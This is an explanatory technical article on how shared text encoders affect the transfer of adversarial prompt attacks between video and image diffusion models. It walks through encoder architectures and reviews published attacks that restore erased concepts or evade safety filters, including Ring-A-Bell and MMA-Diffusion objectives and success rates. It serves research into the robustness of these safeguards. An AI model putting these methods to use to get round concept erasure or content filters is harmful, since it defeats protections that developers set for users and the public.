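# How text encoders affect the transfer of prompt attacks between video diffusion models

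## How a prompt reaches a video model, and what it means for an attack to transfer

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into a short clip. Nearly all current models do this by diffusion, in which a neural network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. That network cannot process words directly, so a separate network, the text encoder, first turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors condition the denoising, meaning that they push each step toward a video that fits the description. Developers seldom train the encoder themselves and instead use one that another team has published, often for a purpose unrelated to video, so many image and video models contain the same few encoders.

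An adversarial prompt is text designed to make a model produce what its developer or user does not want. Building one can take many trials, so it matters whether it also works on models other than the one it was built for. A shared text encoder is an obvious possible cause of transfer, because if two models turn text into vectors in the same way, a prompt that misleads one might mislead the other. One view is that encoders that handle language better stop attacks made of odd characters and word fragments but let fluent rewordings through. A rival view is that the encoder matters less than the rest of the system, especially the network that generates the video. Judging between these views requires knowing what an encoder passes to the rest of the system, which models share an encoder, and how each study defined success.

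### From words to frames

The Wan models, a family of open video models from Alibaba, are a useful example because their technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes each step. Suppose a user types "a red kite over a beach".

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Common words such as "red" usually have their own entry, while a rarer word like "kitesurfer" may be split into two or three fragments. Two encoders with different vocabularies can therefore receive quite different sequences of numbers for the same prompt. Misspelling a word also changes how it is split, and token-level attacks exploit this by adding or replacing characters, tokens or words.

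The text encoder then assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between the vectors, so the one for "kite" comes to reflect that the kite is red and above a beach. The output is the prompt's embedding. Wan's encoder, umT5, produces an embedding with 512 positions and 4,096 numbers at each. The kite prompt fills only a few of these positions, and padding fills the rest.

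The generator, a diffusion transformer, works on a compressed version of the video. Wan's autoencoder shrinks the time axis by a factor of four and each side of the picture by eight. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels becomes a grid of 21 × 90 × 160 cells, which the transformer groups into 2 × 2 patches, and this leaves 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 video tokens. The embedding enters through cross-attention in every block of the transformer. Each video token computes a query vector (Q), each text position supplies a key (K) and a value (V), and the operation is

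softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of the key vectors. In words, every patch of the video scores every position of the text for relevance and takes in a weighted average of what those positions contain. A patch of sky might draw mostly on "kite" and a patch near the bottom mostly on "beach".

The generator learned to use this information in training. The Wan team mixes a real clip in compressed form, x₁, with random noise, x₀, to get x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1. The generator u receives the mixture, t and the text embedding c, and is trained to predict the direction from noise to clip, v = x₁ − x₀. Its loss is the squared error ‖u(x_t, c, t) − v‖². To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the predicted direction, over tens of steps. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels without further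 input from the text.

A video model turns a prompt p into the video D(G(E(p), z)), where E is the text encoder, G is the generator, D is the decoder and z is the starting noise. Every attack through the prompt has to pass through E(p), and two prompts with identical embeddings give identical videos from the same noise, however different they look to a person. G determines what a given embedding turns into, and it includes settings unrelated to language. One is classifier-free guidance, which runs the generator a second time at each step without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Some systems also use a prompt rewriter, a language model that rephrases the user's text before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder never receives the user's own words.

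Developers usually freeze the encoder, leaving its published weights unchanged while the generator trains. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says they do this to save computation and memory for the generator. Freezing also affects security, because anyone can download the same encoder and search for a prompt whose embedding moves toward or away from a chosen point, without running the video model.

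### What the encoders learn

OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pairs of images and captions, according to *oboro* (2025), a report on a text-to-image model. CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. During training, the two encoders process a batch of N pairs, which gives N² possible combinations of a caption with an image. The loss rewards high similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and low similarity for all the mismatches. After training, the vector for the caption "a red kite over a beach" lies close to the vectors for photographs of that scene in a shared space.

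CLIP compares a caption with an image using a single text vector, taken at the end-of-text marker and called the pooled embedding. Image generators often also use the vectors at the individual tokens, which the contrastive loss trains only indirectly. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. The survey by Wang and colleagues notes that CLIP often struggles with detailed descriptions, and *oboro* also lists complex syntax and rendering written words as weaknesses.

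Google trained T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, only on text, by removing random spans from web text and having the model restore them. Its encoder processes the damaged text, and its decoder writes the missing parts. Image and video models generally keep only the encoder, which outputs one vector per token. Each vector can draw on text both before and after its token. T5 is not trained to produce a pooled vector that represents the whole sentence.

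*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) describes umT5, a multilingual descendant of T5 trained with the same fill-in task on 28.8 trillion characters of text in 101 languages, plus six versions of languages in Latin script. The main aim was to balance training across languages. An earlier web corpus had about 70 times as much English as Chinese, and the usual method of evening this out still led to 3.4 times as much training on English. UniMax instead splits the training budget equally among languages, as long as no text repeats more than a set number of times. The tokenizer's vocabulary is balanced in the same way, which leaves fewer entries for Latin-script words and makes tokens shorter on average. English text may therefore split into different tokens in umT5 than in T5, so an attack that depends on a particular split in one may not produce that split in the other.

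Chung and colleagues filtered that corpus to remove pages with words from a list of offensive terms, but kept a random 0.1 percent of them so that the model would have some exposure to any term. The encoder may therefore still represent concepts that a video developer later removes from the video data.

Multimodal language models are the newest choice. They start as ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and are then trained further on images with questions and instructions. A video model takes their internal states from a late layer, one vector per token, as the embedding, and does not use the text they would write. These models normally have causal attention, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. In the example prompt, the state at "kite" can reflect "red" but not "beach".

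| Encoder | Vocabulary | Numbers per token | Length limit in use | Pooled vector from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 49,400 | 768 | 77 tokens | yes |
| T5-XXL | about 32,100 | 4,096 | 77 to 512 tokens, by model | no |
| umT5-XXL | about 256,000 | 4,096 | 512 tokens in Wan | no |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (multimodal language model) | about 152,000 | 3,584 | varies by model | no |

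### Which video models use which encoder

The early open video models were developed from Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a CLIP encoder, and kept that encoder. Later work most often cites ModelScope's 2023 text-to-video model as an example. Much of the field then switched to T5, and since late 2024 some models have also used multimodal language models as encoders. The table lists models whose encoders are public. For models with more than one encoder, the second column gives the one that supplies the main per-token embedding, if there is a single one.

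| Video model | Main text encoder | Other text encoders | Documented in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP (OpenCLIP ViT-H) | none | released weights |
| VideoCrafter1, Lavie | CLIP | none | Wang and colleagues |
| Open-Sora (first version) | T5-XXL | none | Wang and colleagues |
| CogVideoX | T5 | none | *Wan* |
| Mochi 1, LTX-Video | T5-XXL | none | Wang and colleagues |
| Open-Sora-Plan | mT5-XXL, an earlier multilingual T5 | none | Wang and colleagues |
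| Wan 2.1 | umT5 | none | *Wan* |
| Wan 2.2, SkyReels-V2, LongCat-Video | umT5 | none | released code |
| Movie Gen | MetaCLIP, UL2 and ByT5 together | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Step-Video-T2V | Step-LLM, a language model | CLIP | Wang and colleagues |
| HunyuanVideo | multimodal language model | CLIP-Large, pooled | *HunyuanVideo* report |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Glyph-ByT5 | *HunyuanVideo 1.5* report |

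The table lists T5 as CogVideoX's encoder because the published CogVideoX weights load T5, and the Wan team also cites the model as a user of T5. Wang and colleagues instead group CogVideoX with models that use large language models such as Llama or ChatGLM as encoders.

The umT5 row matters for transfer because it includes many models. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) compared Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, LongCat-Video, SkyReels-V2, LTX-Video and CogVideoX, among other open models. All six use an encoder from the T5 line, and four of them use umT5. Wan's image-to-video variant also uses CLIP's image encoder, but that processes the user's starting picture, not the prompt.

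Wan's developers gave three reasons for choosing umT5. It handles Chinese and English well, including text that should appear in the picture. It did better at composition than language models with one-directional attention under the same conditions. Training also converged faster with it at equal size. To support the choice, they trained their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on images and changed only the text encoder. The training loss was lower with umT5 than with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GLM-4-9B, two text-only language models, even after they added an adapter to compensate for the one-directional attention.

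umT5 lost its advantage when the team compared it with Qwen-VL-7B, a multimodal language model. They used the FID score, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). The score was 43.01 with umT5, 43.72 with Qwen-VL-7B's last layer, and 42.91 with its second-to-last layer. The team called these results comparable and kept umT5, the smaller encoder. None of the three reasons concerns attacks, and neither loss nor FID measures how an encoder responds to adversarial text.

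Tencent's team had gone the other way a few months earlier. In *HunyuanVideo* (2024) it set out three advantages of a multimodal language model:

- compared with T5, its training on images with instructions brings text and images closer together in its internal space, which makes it easier for the generator to follow instructions;
- compared with CLIP, it is better at describing details of an image and at complex reasoning;
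- it can follow a system instruction placed before the user's prompt, which helps the embedding concentrate on the important parts.

Under causal attention, every token in the prompt can attend to the instruction before it, so the embedding of "a red kite over a beach" depends on text the user didn't write. Two video models that use the same language model with different instructions would therefore embed the same prompt differently.

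The team acknowledged that T5's two-directional attention gives better guidance to a diffusion model, so it added a token refiner, a small network with two-directional attention, between the language model and the generator. It also kept CLIP. The language model's per-token vectors enter the generator as a sequence, at first in a separate stream and later joined to the video tokens, so that text and video attend to each other. CLIP-Large processes the same prompt, and its vector at the last real token is combined with the signal that encodes how far denoising has progressed. That signal sets the scale and offset of activations throughout the network. The report calls this global guidance, since it applies a summary of the prompt everywhere at once, while the sequence lets individual patches draw on individual words.

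An attacker therefore cannot treat HunyuanVideo as a model without CLIP. Its successor, described in the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), has no equivalent of the CLIP summary. Its two text channels are Qwen2.5-VL and Glyph-ByT5, a byte-level encoder that helps the model draw legible writing. *Aquarius* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ByteDance models. The one with 2 billion parameters uses mT5-XXL and cross-attention, while the one with 13.4 billion is much like the original HunyuanVideo, with a multimodal language model, joint streams and an added CLIP vector. ByteDance's engineers reasoned that a small model should use its capacity for the picture and that only a large one has enough capacity to process text at length.

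Models with the same encoder can also differ in how text enters them. Shi and colleagues place the first Open-Sora and Wan in the cross-attention group, and CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Open-Sora 2.0 in the joint group. So although CogVideoX and the first Open-Sora both use T5, they process its output differently.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux

Much of the experimental work on encoders and attacks concerns image models, two of which combine CLIP with T5. One is Stable Diffusion 3.5, which follows the Stable Diffusion 3 design from *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). It sends the prompt to three encoders: OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP from the OpenCLIP project, and T5-XXL.

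The text encoders' outputs take two routes into the network. In the first, the model joins the two pooled CLIP vectors, of 768 and 1,280 numbers, into one vector of 2,048, which it combines with the time signal to adjust the whole network. The second route is a sequence of 154 positions. For each of the first 77, the model joins the two CLIP token vectors into one of 2,048 numbers and pads it with zeros to T5's width of 4,096. The 77 T5 vectors fill the remaining positions. In version 3.5, T5 may take up to 256 tokens, according to Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* page, while CLIP stays at 77, so any text past CLIP's limit affects the image only through T5.

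During training, the developers set each encoder's output to zero with a probability of about 46 percent, independently of the others. All three outputs are zero in roughly one step out of ten (0.464³ ≈ 0.10), and one or two are zero in many other steps, so the generator learns to work with any subset. When the developers removed T5 and asked people to compare the results with those of the full model, the reduced version won 50 percent of comparisons on aesthetics, 46 percent on following the prompt and 38 percent on written text in the image. CLIP alone therefore provides enough information to produce the requested picture for most ordinary prompts.

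Flux, from Black Forest Labs, has two encoders and divides their roles more strictly. Its developers published code but no full technical report, and the best description is Greenberg's (2025) reverse-engineered account, *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. T5 supplies the whole sequence of per-token vectors, which has up to 512 positions of 4,096 numbers in the version Greenberg describes and up to 256 positions in the faster "schnell" variant. CLIP supplies only its pooled vector, which the model adds to the time signal. Flux's generator therefore receives no CLIP vectors for individual tokens, whereas in Stable Diffusion 3.5 such vectors fill at most half of the sequence. An attack on CLIP can affect Flux only through the pooled vector, although that vector still acts on every part of the image. HunyuanVideo's layout is based on Flux's, with a multimodal language model in place of T5.

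### Three aims that go by the name of attack

Studies of adversarial prompts report an attack success rate, the share of prompts that a classifier or a person judges to have produced the targeted output. The meaning of this rate depends on the attacker's aim, and three aims get confused with one another.

An attacker may want to degrade the video. For example, a small change to a prompt for a red kite over a beach might produce an empty beach, or a kite that flickers from frame to frame. Researchers measure this as a drop in motion quality or in how well the video matches the text. Many prompt changes can do this, since nearly any large shift in the embedding will spoil something. The same prompt may degrade two models in different ways.

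Restoring an erased concept is a narrower goal. Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer generates a chosen thing. Suppose a developer has erased kites, and "a red kite over a beach" now gives only sand and sky. The attacker looks for other text that brings the kite back, and succeeds if a detector or a person finds a kite in the video. The text's embedding has to fall in a region that the generator still turns into kites. The outcome also depends on where the developer made the change. If the developer changed the generator so that it no longer responds to one region of embeddings, another region may still produce kites. If the developer changed the encoder, the attacker faces an encoder that no longer matches the public copy.

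When an attack has to evade a filter, its success also depends on that filter, which is separate from the generator. A filter may inspect the prompt, the finished video or both, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes the filter and the video still contains the intended content. A high success rate may therefore reflect a weak filter, while a low rate may mean that the filter blocked prompts from which the encoder and generator would have produced the content. If the filter has its own text encoder, as some do, an attack that seems to transfer between video models may actually be transferring between their filters.

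Results for one attack aim are little evidence about the others. For example, gibberish that ruins a video shows that the encoder is sensitive to gibberish, but not whether gibberish could make the same model generate a specific erased object.

### What counts as transfer

An attack transfers when a prompt optimized on one model succeeds on another. The attacker uses access to a source model to search for a prompt, then submits it unchanged to a target model. The target receives only the text, which it tokenizes and embeds itself before generating a video from the embedding.

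Studies can measure transfer in two ways. Suppose an attacker optimizes 100 prompts on model A and 80 of them work there. Forty of those 80 also work on model B, as do 5 of the 20 that failed on A. The attack success rate on B is then 45 percent, while the share of working attacks that carry over is 50 percent. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often plain requests for the same content succeed on B. If 30 of 100 plain requests already succeed, the attack has added about 15 percentage points, and most of the apparent transfer reflects how often B produces this content without the attack.

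In same-encoder transfer, the two models compute the same embedding from the same text and differ only in what comes afterwards. This requires identical encoder weights, not just a shared name. ModelScope and Stable Diffusion 3 use CLIP encoders with different weights, and the two CLIP encoders inside Stable Diffusion 3 produce vectors of different lengths. Even with identical weights, the embeddings can still differ if one model takes the last layer and the other the second-to-last, if they cut off long prompts at different points, or if one places an instruction before the prompt. Components that each developer trains along with the generator, such as HunyuanVideo's token refiner, are best counted as part of the generator.

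An attack that transfers between models with different encoders, for instance from CogVideoX with T5 to HunyuanVideo with its language model, has to work despite changes in vocabulary, training data and the geometry of the embedding space. If a prompt still works, it must rely on something the two encoders have in common. That could be the plain meaning of the words, which any competent encoder will represent, or associations that both encoders learned from similar text. Some pairs of models fall between the same-encoder and different-encoder cases. Flux and HunyuanVideo share a CLIP summary vector but not the encoder for the sequence, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux share T5-XXL and one CLIP encoder but connect them differently.

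Pairs of models from one family are poor evidence for the encoder's role in transfer. Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 both use umT5, but they also share a developer, related designs and probably much of their training data, any of which could explain why an attack works on both. A better test would train copies of one generator on the same data, each with a different encoder, and then try attack prompts found on one copy on the others. The Wan team trained such copies to compare encoders, but measured only loss and image quality.

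## The view that attacks travel with a shared text encoder

Without such a test, this view rests on how these systems are built and on experiments with image models. Every prompt passes through the encoder, so if an attacker finds a text that a shared encoder confuses with another, all the models that use that encoder share the weakness, including ones the attacker has never run.

The same reasoning appeared earlier in work on image classifiers. Developers often build a classifier by keeping the early layers of a published network, called the teacher, and retraining only the rest. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022) summarises an attack that alters an image until its internal representation at a chosen layer of the teacher matches that of a different image, so that the retrained classifier gives both images the same label. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019)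 assumes the attacker has only the teacher, without access to the retrained model or even the names of its classes.

### Identical embeddings and close ones

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes Stable Diffusion as a decoder applied to the output of a denoiser, which takes random noise and an encoded prompt as input. A video model has the same form, D(G(E(p), z)), where E is the text encoder, p the prompt, z the noise, G the generator and D the decoder. In any such model, two prompts with identical embeddings therefore give identical output from the same noise. This is true of small image models and large video models, whatever the generator's weights, training data or architecture, as long as the text reaches the generator only through E and not also through another route, such as a second encoder.

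Exact matches between prompt embeddings are mostly trivial. CLIP's tokenizer converts capitals to lower case, so "A Red Kite" and "a red kite" have the same CLIP embedding. Two long prompts that differ only after CLIP's 77-token limit also match. T5's tokenizer keeps capitals, so the kite prompts would have different T5 embeddings.

If two prompts are equivalent in one model, they are also equivalent in any other model with the same text encoder, but the output they produce may differ between models. For example, if some odd text q has the same embedding as "a red kite over a beach", every generator with that encoder handles q as it handles the kite prompt. A generator that cannot draw kites will therefore not draw one for q.

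Prompts that an attacker finds by search usually come close to a chosen embedding without reaching it. To see what remains of the argument, fix the noise z and write F(e) for the output that a generator and its decoder produce from embedding e. Move from e to e′ in a straight line, in many small steps. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance along the way, the total change obeys

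‖F(e′) − F(e)‖ ≤ L · ‖e′ − e‖.

The distance ‖e′ − e‖ depends only on the encoder and the two prompts, so it is the same for every model that uses the encoder in the same way. The sensitivity L depends on the generator and can differ widely between models.

The guidance scale, which users can change, also affects how much the model's predictions differ between two prompts. Under classifier-free guidance, the prediction at each step is u(∅) + α(u(c) − u(∅)), where c is the prompt's embedding, ∅ stands for an empty prompt and α is the guidance scale. For two embeddings c and c′ and the same noisy input, the u(∅) terms cancel, so the predictions differ by α(u(c) − u(c′)). Raising α from 5 to 10 doubles this difference at that step, with the same encoder and the same weights. Later steps may widen the gap or close it.

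The bound also gives a safe distance. Suppose a detector scores how clearly a kite appears in a video, the video from the plain kite prompt scores s, and the detector reports a kite at t or above. If L is now the maximum rate at which that score changes with the embedding, any prompt whose embedding lies within (s − t)/L of the plain prompt's must also produce a kite. A less sensitive generator has a larger safe distance, so a rough match between the embeddings is enough to produce a kite.

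### A worked example

An imaginary encoder E turns each text into an embedding of two numbers. It places "a red kite over a beach" at (4, 3). An attacker searches with E alone and finds two prompts that don't mention a kite. Prompt X is at (3.7, 3.4), a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the kite prompt. Prompt Y is at (3.94, 3.08), a distance of 0.1 from the kite prompt.

Generators A and B both use E. For an embedding (a, b), the kite score is 2a in A's output and 6a − 8b + 8 in B's. The sensitivity is 2 for A and 10 for B, the lengths of the vectors (2, 0) and (6, −8). Generator C uses another encoder, which places the kite prompt at (1, 5), X at (2, 4) and Y at (4, 1). Its kite score is −0.6a + 0.8b + 4.6, with a sensitivity of 1. The detector reports a kite when the kite score is 5 or more.

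| Generator | Encoder | Sensitivity | Score for the kite prompt | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 2 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| B | E | 10 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| C | another | 1 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

X produces a kite on A but fails on B, even though both models receive the same embedding. A's safe distance is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, while B's is 0.3. Y lies within both distances, so it works on both models. An attacker who knows nothing about B can therefore improve the odds of success there by choosing a prompt whose embedding under E is closer to that of the kite prompt.

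On C, Y does worse than X even though it matches the kite prompt better under E. X happens to lie near the kite prompt in C's own encoder and produces a kite, while Y lies 5 units away and fails. C is the least sensitive of the three models, but its low sensitivity doesn't make up for that distance. Success on C depends on what the two encoders have in common, which the bound does not account for.

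Concept erasure reverses the argument. Suppose A's developer edits the generator so that its kite score becomes 2a − 7. The plain kite prompt and any text with the same embedding now score 1, and any text within 1 unit of that embedding scores at most 3. A close match to the plain request is therefore guaranteed to fail. An attacker who wants the kite back needs a more distant embedding, such as (6, 3), which is 2 units past the plain prompt in the kite direction and scores exactly 5.

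### Three objectives for attacks on CLIP

Researchers based several attacks on this reasoning while CLIP was the standard encoder for image generators. Three of them use the encoder in different ways, and the bound supports them to different degrees.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, push the embedding away from the user's prompt. They call the attack query-free because the search never runs the image generator, whereas an earlier method needed 10,000 runs for each attack. For a prompt x and an altered prompt x′ with five extra characters, the objective is

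minimise cos(E(x), E(x′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A second version tries to remove one object and leave the rest of the picture alone. It compares sentences with and without the object, finds the positions in the embedding that change in a consistent direction, and minimises the similarity on those positions only. For the kite prompt, it would aim for an empty beach.

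The bound gives little reason to expect transfer from an attack that pushes the embedding away from that of the original prompt, because it limits how much the output can change but sets no minimum. In the worked example, generator A does not use the second coordinate, so moving the embedding from (4, 3) to (4, 9) has no effect on A's output but ruins the kite in B's. A large distance in the shared encoder's embedding space makes damage possible on every model, but whether it occurs depends on the generator.

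Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, aim to bring back a concept that a developer has tried to remove. They start with N pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "a kite above a field" and "a cloud above a field". The concept's direction is the average difference between the embeddings,

ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ [E(pᵢ with the concept) − E(pᵢ without it)].

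Averaging matters because a single pair also reflects its setting, in this case the field. Over many settings those contributions tend to cancel and the concept remains. The attack adds this direction to the embedding of a starting prompt p, with a strength η, and looks for a text p̂ whose embedding is close to the sum:

minimise ‖E(p̂) − (E(p) + η·ĉ)‖².

If ĉ were (2, 0) in the worked example, the kite prompt with η = 1 would give the target (6, 3), where the edited generator draws a kite again. The method assumes that the developer removed the link between the ordinary words and the picture but left other ways to produce the concept. The attack uses only the encoder, so it cannot check whether this is true of a particular edit.

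Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MMA-Diffusion*, a study mainly of evading safety filters, match the embedding of a chosen target prompt:

maximise cos(E(p_target), E(p_adv)).

This objective fits the factorization argument best, because if the two prompts' embeddings matched exactly, every generator that uses the encoder would treat the prompts alike. But cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) have a similarity of 1 even though they are 5 units apart. Yang and colleagues also write the embedding as a single vector, while Stable Diffusion's generator receives one vector per token. Two prompts can have similar summary vectors but quite different token vectors. A high score on this objective therefore makes similar pictures likely but does not guarantee them.

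### What the original experiments found

Zhuang and colleagues tested their attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which uses the same text encoder they had used for the search, the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14. They generated ten images for each of 20 prompts and used a CLIP model to score how well the images matched the original text. The average CLIP score fell from 0.277 without an attack to 0.203 with the best search method. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271, so searching with the encoder found far more damaging text than chance did. When the aim was to remove a single object, the score for that object fell from 0.229 to 0.186.

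These figures show that damage to an embedding also affects the picture. They don't measure transfer between models, because the experiment had only one. A later study that follows the same approach doesn't measure it either. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor, by changing one or more characters in the prompt. SDXL has two text encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-bigG/14, and the search for SDXL lowered the average similarity in both. With two characters changed, SDXL drew something completely different for two of the five captions they show. They optimized the prompts for SDXL's own encoders, so this too was an attack on a generator through the encoders it uses.

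Hsu and colleagues came closer to a transfer test. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 to search for prompts, then ran the same prompts on Stable Diffusion and on versions of it with different methods of concept removal. Erased Stable Diffusion, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not retrain parts of the generator. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each denoising step away from listed concepts, at a strength the user can set, without changing the model's weights. The table gives the share of 250 prompts that led to images an image classifier labeled violent or otherwise inappropriate, with no filter on the output.

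| Target model | Original prompts | Query-free attack | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 62.0% | 58.4% | 97.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 60.4% | 62.0% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion with negative prompts | 28.0% | 24.8% | 80.0% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 50.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 34.0% | 32.8% | 76.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 42.4% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 20.8% | 24.2% | 50.0% |
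| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 16.0% | 14.8% | 19.2% |

One set of prompts, made without access to any of the targets, raised the success rate on all eight. Most of the gains were large, as expected if attacks travel with a shared text encoder. But the attack's success rate ranged from 19 to 98 percent, and on Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting it was only about three percentage points above that of the original prompts. All the removal methods in the table act after the text encoder. The three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion use the same weights, yet changing the setting cut the attack's success rate from 76 to 19 percent.

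The results for nudity, on 95 prompts, range similarly, from 35 percent with negative prompts to 94 percent on plain Stable Diffusion. A handful of examples show the same pattern for harmless concepts. A version of Erased Stable Diffusion with cars removed generated cars again, and three edited models recovered the style of Van Gogh. According to an appendix, the targets use different versions of the CLIP text encoder and still produce similar images from the same prompt. If so, some of this is transfer between related encoders, and the table does not cleanly test transfer through a shared one.

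Yang and colleagues report the most direct figures on transfer. They optimized prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5, generated four images for each and counted a success if at least one showed the targeted content. Averaged over three detectors, the success rate of these prompts was 83.4 percent on v1.5, 73.7 percent on SDXL and 76.7 percent on Safe Latent Diffusion. Human-written prompts from an existing collection succeeded 61.3 percent of the time on v1.5 and only 7.3 percent on SDXL. SDXL therefore did not simply produce such images more readily, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts asked for different things.

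Allowing four images per prompt also makes the transfer look better. With one image per prompt, the success rate was 67.5 percent on v1.5 and 44.8 percent on SDXL, about two thirds as high. With four images, the SDXL rate was nearly nine tenths of the v1.5 rate.

Yang and colleagues explain the result on SDXL by supposing that text encoders with different structures learn similar spaces from similar data. A simpler possible explanation is that SDXL shares an encoder with v1.5. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, one of SDXL's two encoders is CLIP ViT-L/14, which v1.5 also uses, so the attack had already matched 768 of the 2,048 numbers that SDXL receives at each token. Running the prompts on SDXL with each encoder switched off in turn would show which explanation is right. Safe Latent Diffusion shares both its encoder and its generator's weights with Stable Diffusion, and its rate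 was only three points higher than SDXL's.

### Ordinary sentences that CLIP confuses

The best evidence for this view comes from a study of ordinary sentences rather than strange text. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) looked for pairs of sentences with different meanings but nearly the same CLIP embedding, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". A generator that receives nearly the same embedding for both sentences should draw nearly the same picture, so at least one picture would be wrong. They used a separate language encoder to check that the meanings differed. They then used a language model to sort the pairs into 14 kinds of confusion, including negation, quantities and spatial relations, and to write new pairs of each kind.

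The team tested 100 new pairs, each on a model chosen at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and Midjourney 5.1. Two of the researchers judged the images without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one image was wrong for 80 percent of the pairs, compared with about 20 percent for pairs produced by the same procedure without the search for similar embeddings. The failure rate also rose roughly in step with CLIP similarity, as would be expected if closeness in the encoder causes the failures. A general weakness of image generators explains this pattern less well.

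The failures also appeared in video. VideoFusion, an open text-to-video model, showed a spinning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest". The two states can look the same in a still image, so this mistake is visible only in video. The video evidence is limited to selected examples, with no failure rate. Tong and colleagues draw a wider conclusion about algorithmic monoculture, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. They add that correcting CLIP would not be enough to fix existing models, since most of their generators would need retraining on the new embeddings.

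In a smaller experiment in the same study, the team took 27 inputs from the figures of an earlier version of the paper and ran them on DeepFloyd, an image model with a T5 encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public. About 71 percent led to failures on DeepFloyd and 69 percent on DALL-E 3. These rates can't be compared with the 80 percent above, because the inputs were chosen as striking failures and there was no comparison set. Even so, many of these failures did not depend on a shared CLIP encoder. The encoders may have similar blind spots because they learned from similar text, or negation and counting may be hard for image generators whatever encoder they use.

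Tong and colleagues then repeated the search with T5 in place of CLIP and found eight kinds of confusion. They describe two, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as specific to T5, and show examples that fail on DeepFloyd but not on SDXL. But their list for CLIP also includes differences in time, so pronouns are the clearer case. Supporting this view requires failures that occur in models with one encoder but not in models with another, and the paper gives only a few examples.

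### What sharing an encoder leaves unexplained

Image models that share a text encoder tend to have much else in common. Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 were both trained further from the same earlier version, and the edited models in the Ring-A-Bell experiment are modifications of Stable Diffusion. When an attack prompt works on two such models, the encoder, the inherited weights and the training images are all possible causes.

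An attack that leaves the prompt unchanged shows how much the other causes can contribute to transfer. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reports such an attack on image editing models, which take a picture and a text instruction. The researchers added faint noise to the picture, optimized to disturb one model's denoiser, and gave the same altered picture to other models. They measured success by how much the CLIP score between the result and the instruction dropped. On the scale used here, an undisturbed edit scores about 32 to 35.

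Noise made for Stable Diffusion v1.5 lowered the score by 4.9 points on v1.5 and by 4.8 on v1.4. The text encoder cannot explain this nearly perfect transfer, because the words, and so their embeddings, never changed. The same noise lowered the score by about 3.6 points on v2.1, although v2.1 has a different CLIP encoder. It lowered the score by only 1.2 points on InstructPix2Pix, an editing model derived from v1.5 with the same text encoder. The researchers attribute this smaller drop to differences in architecture.

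Prompt attacks may transfer for a different reason, since image noise and prompt characters enter the model at different places. But given this evidence, we would expect attacks to transfer between v1.4 and v1.5 even if the encoder played no special part.

The view's second weak point is the link between an encoder and the model built on it. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and attacks them by altering the images rather than the prompts. Different image encoders relied on different regions of the same picture, which weakened transfer between them. The regions an encoder relied on by itself also differed from those the full model relied on when it wrote its answer, so an attack could disturb the encoder and still miss what the rest of the system used. Text encoders may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a large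 shift in an embedding means a large shift in the output.

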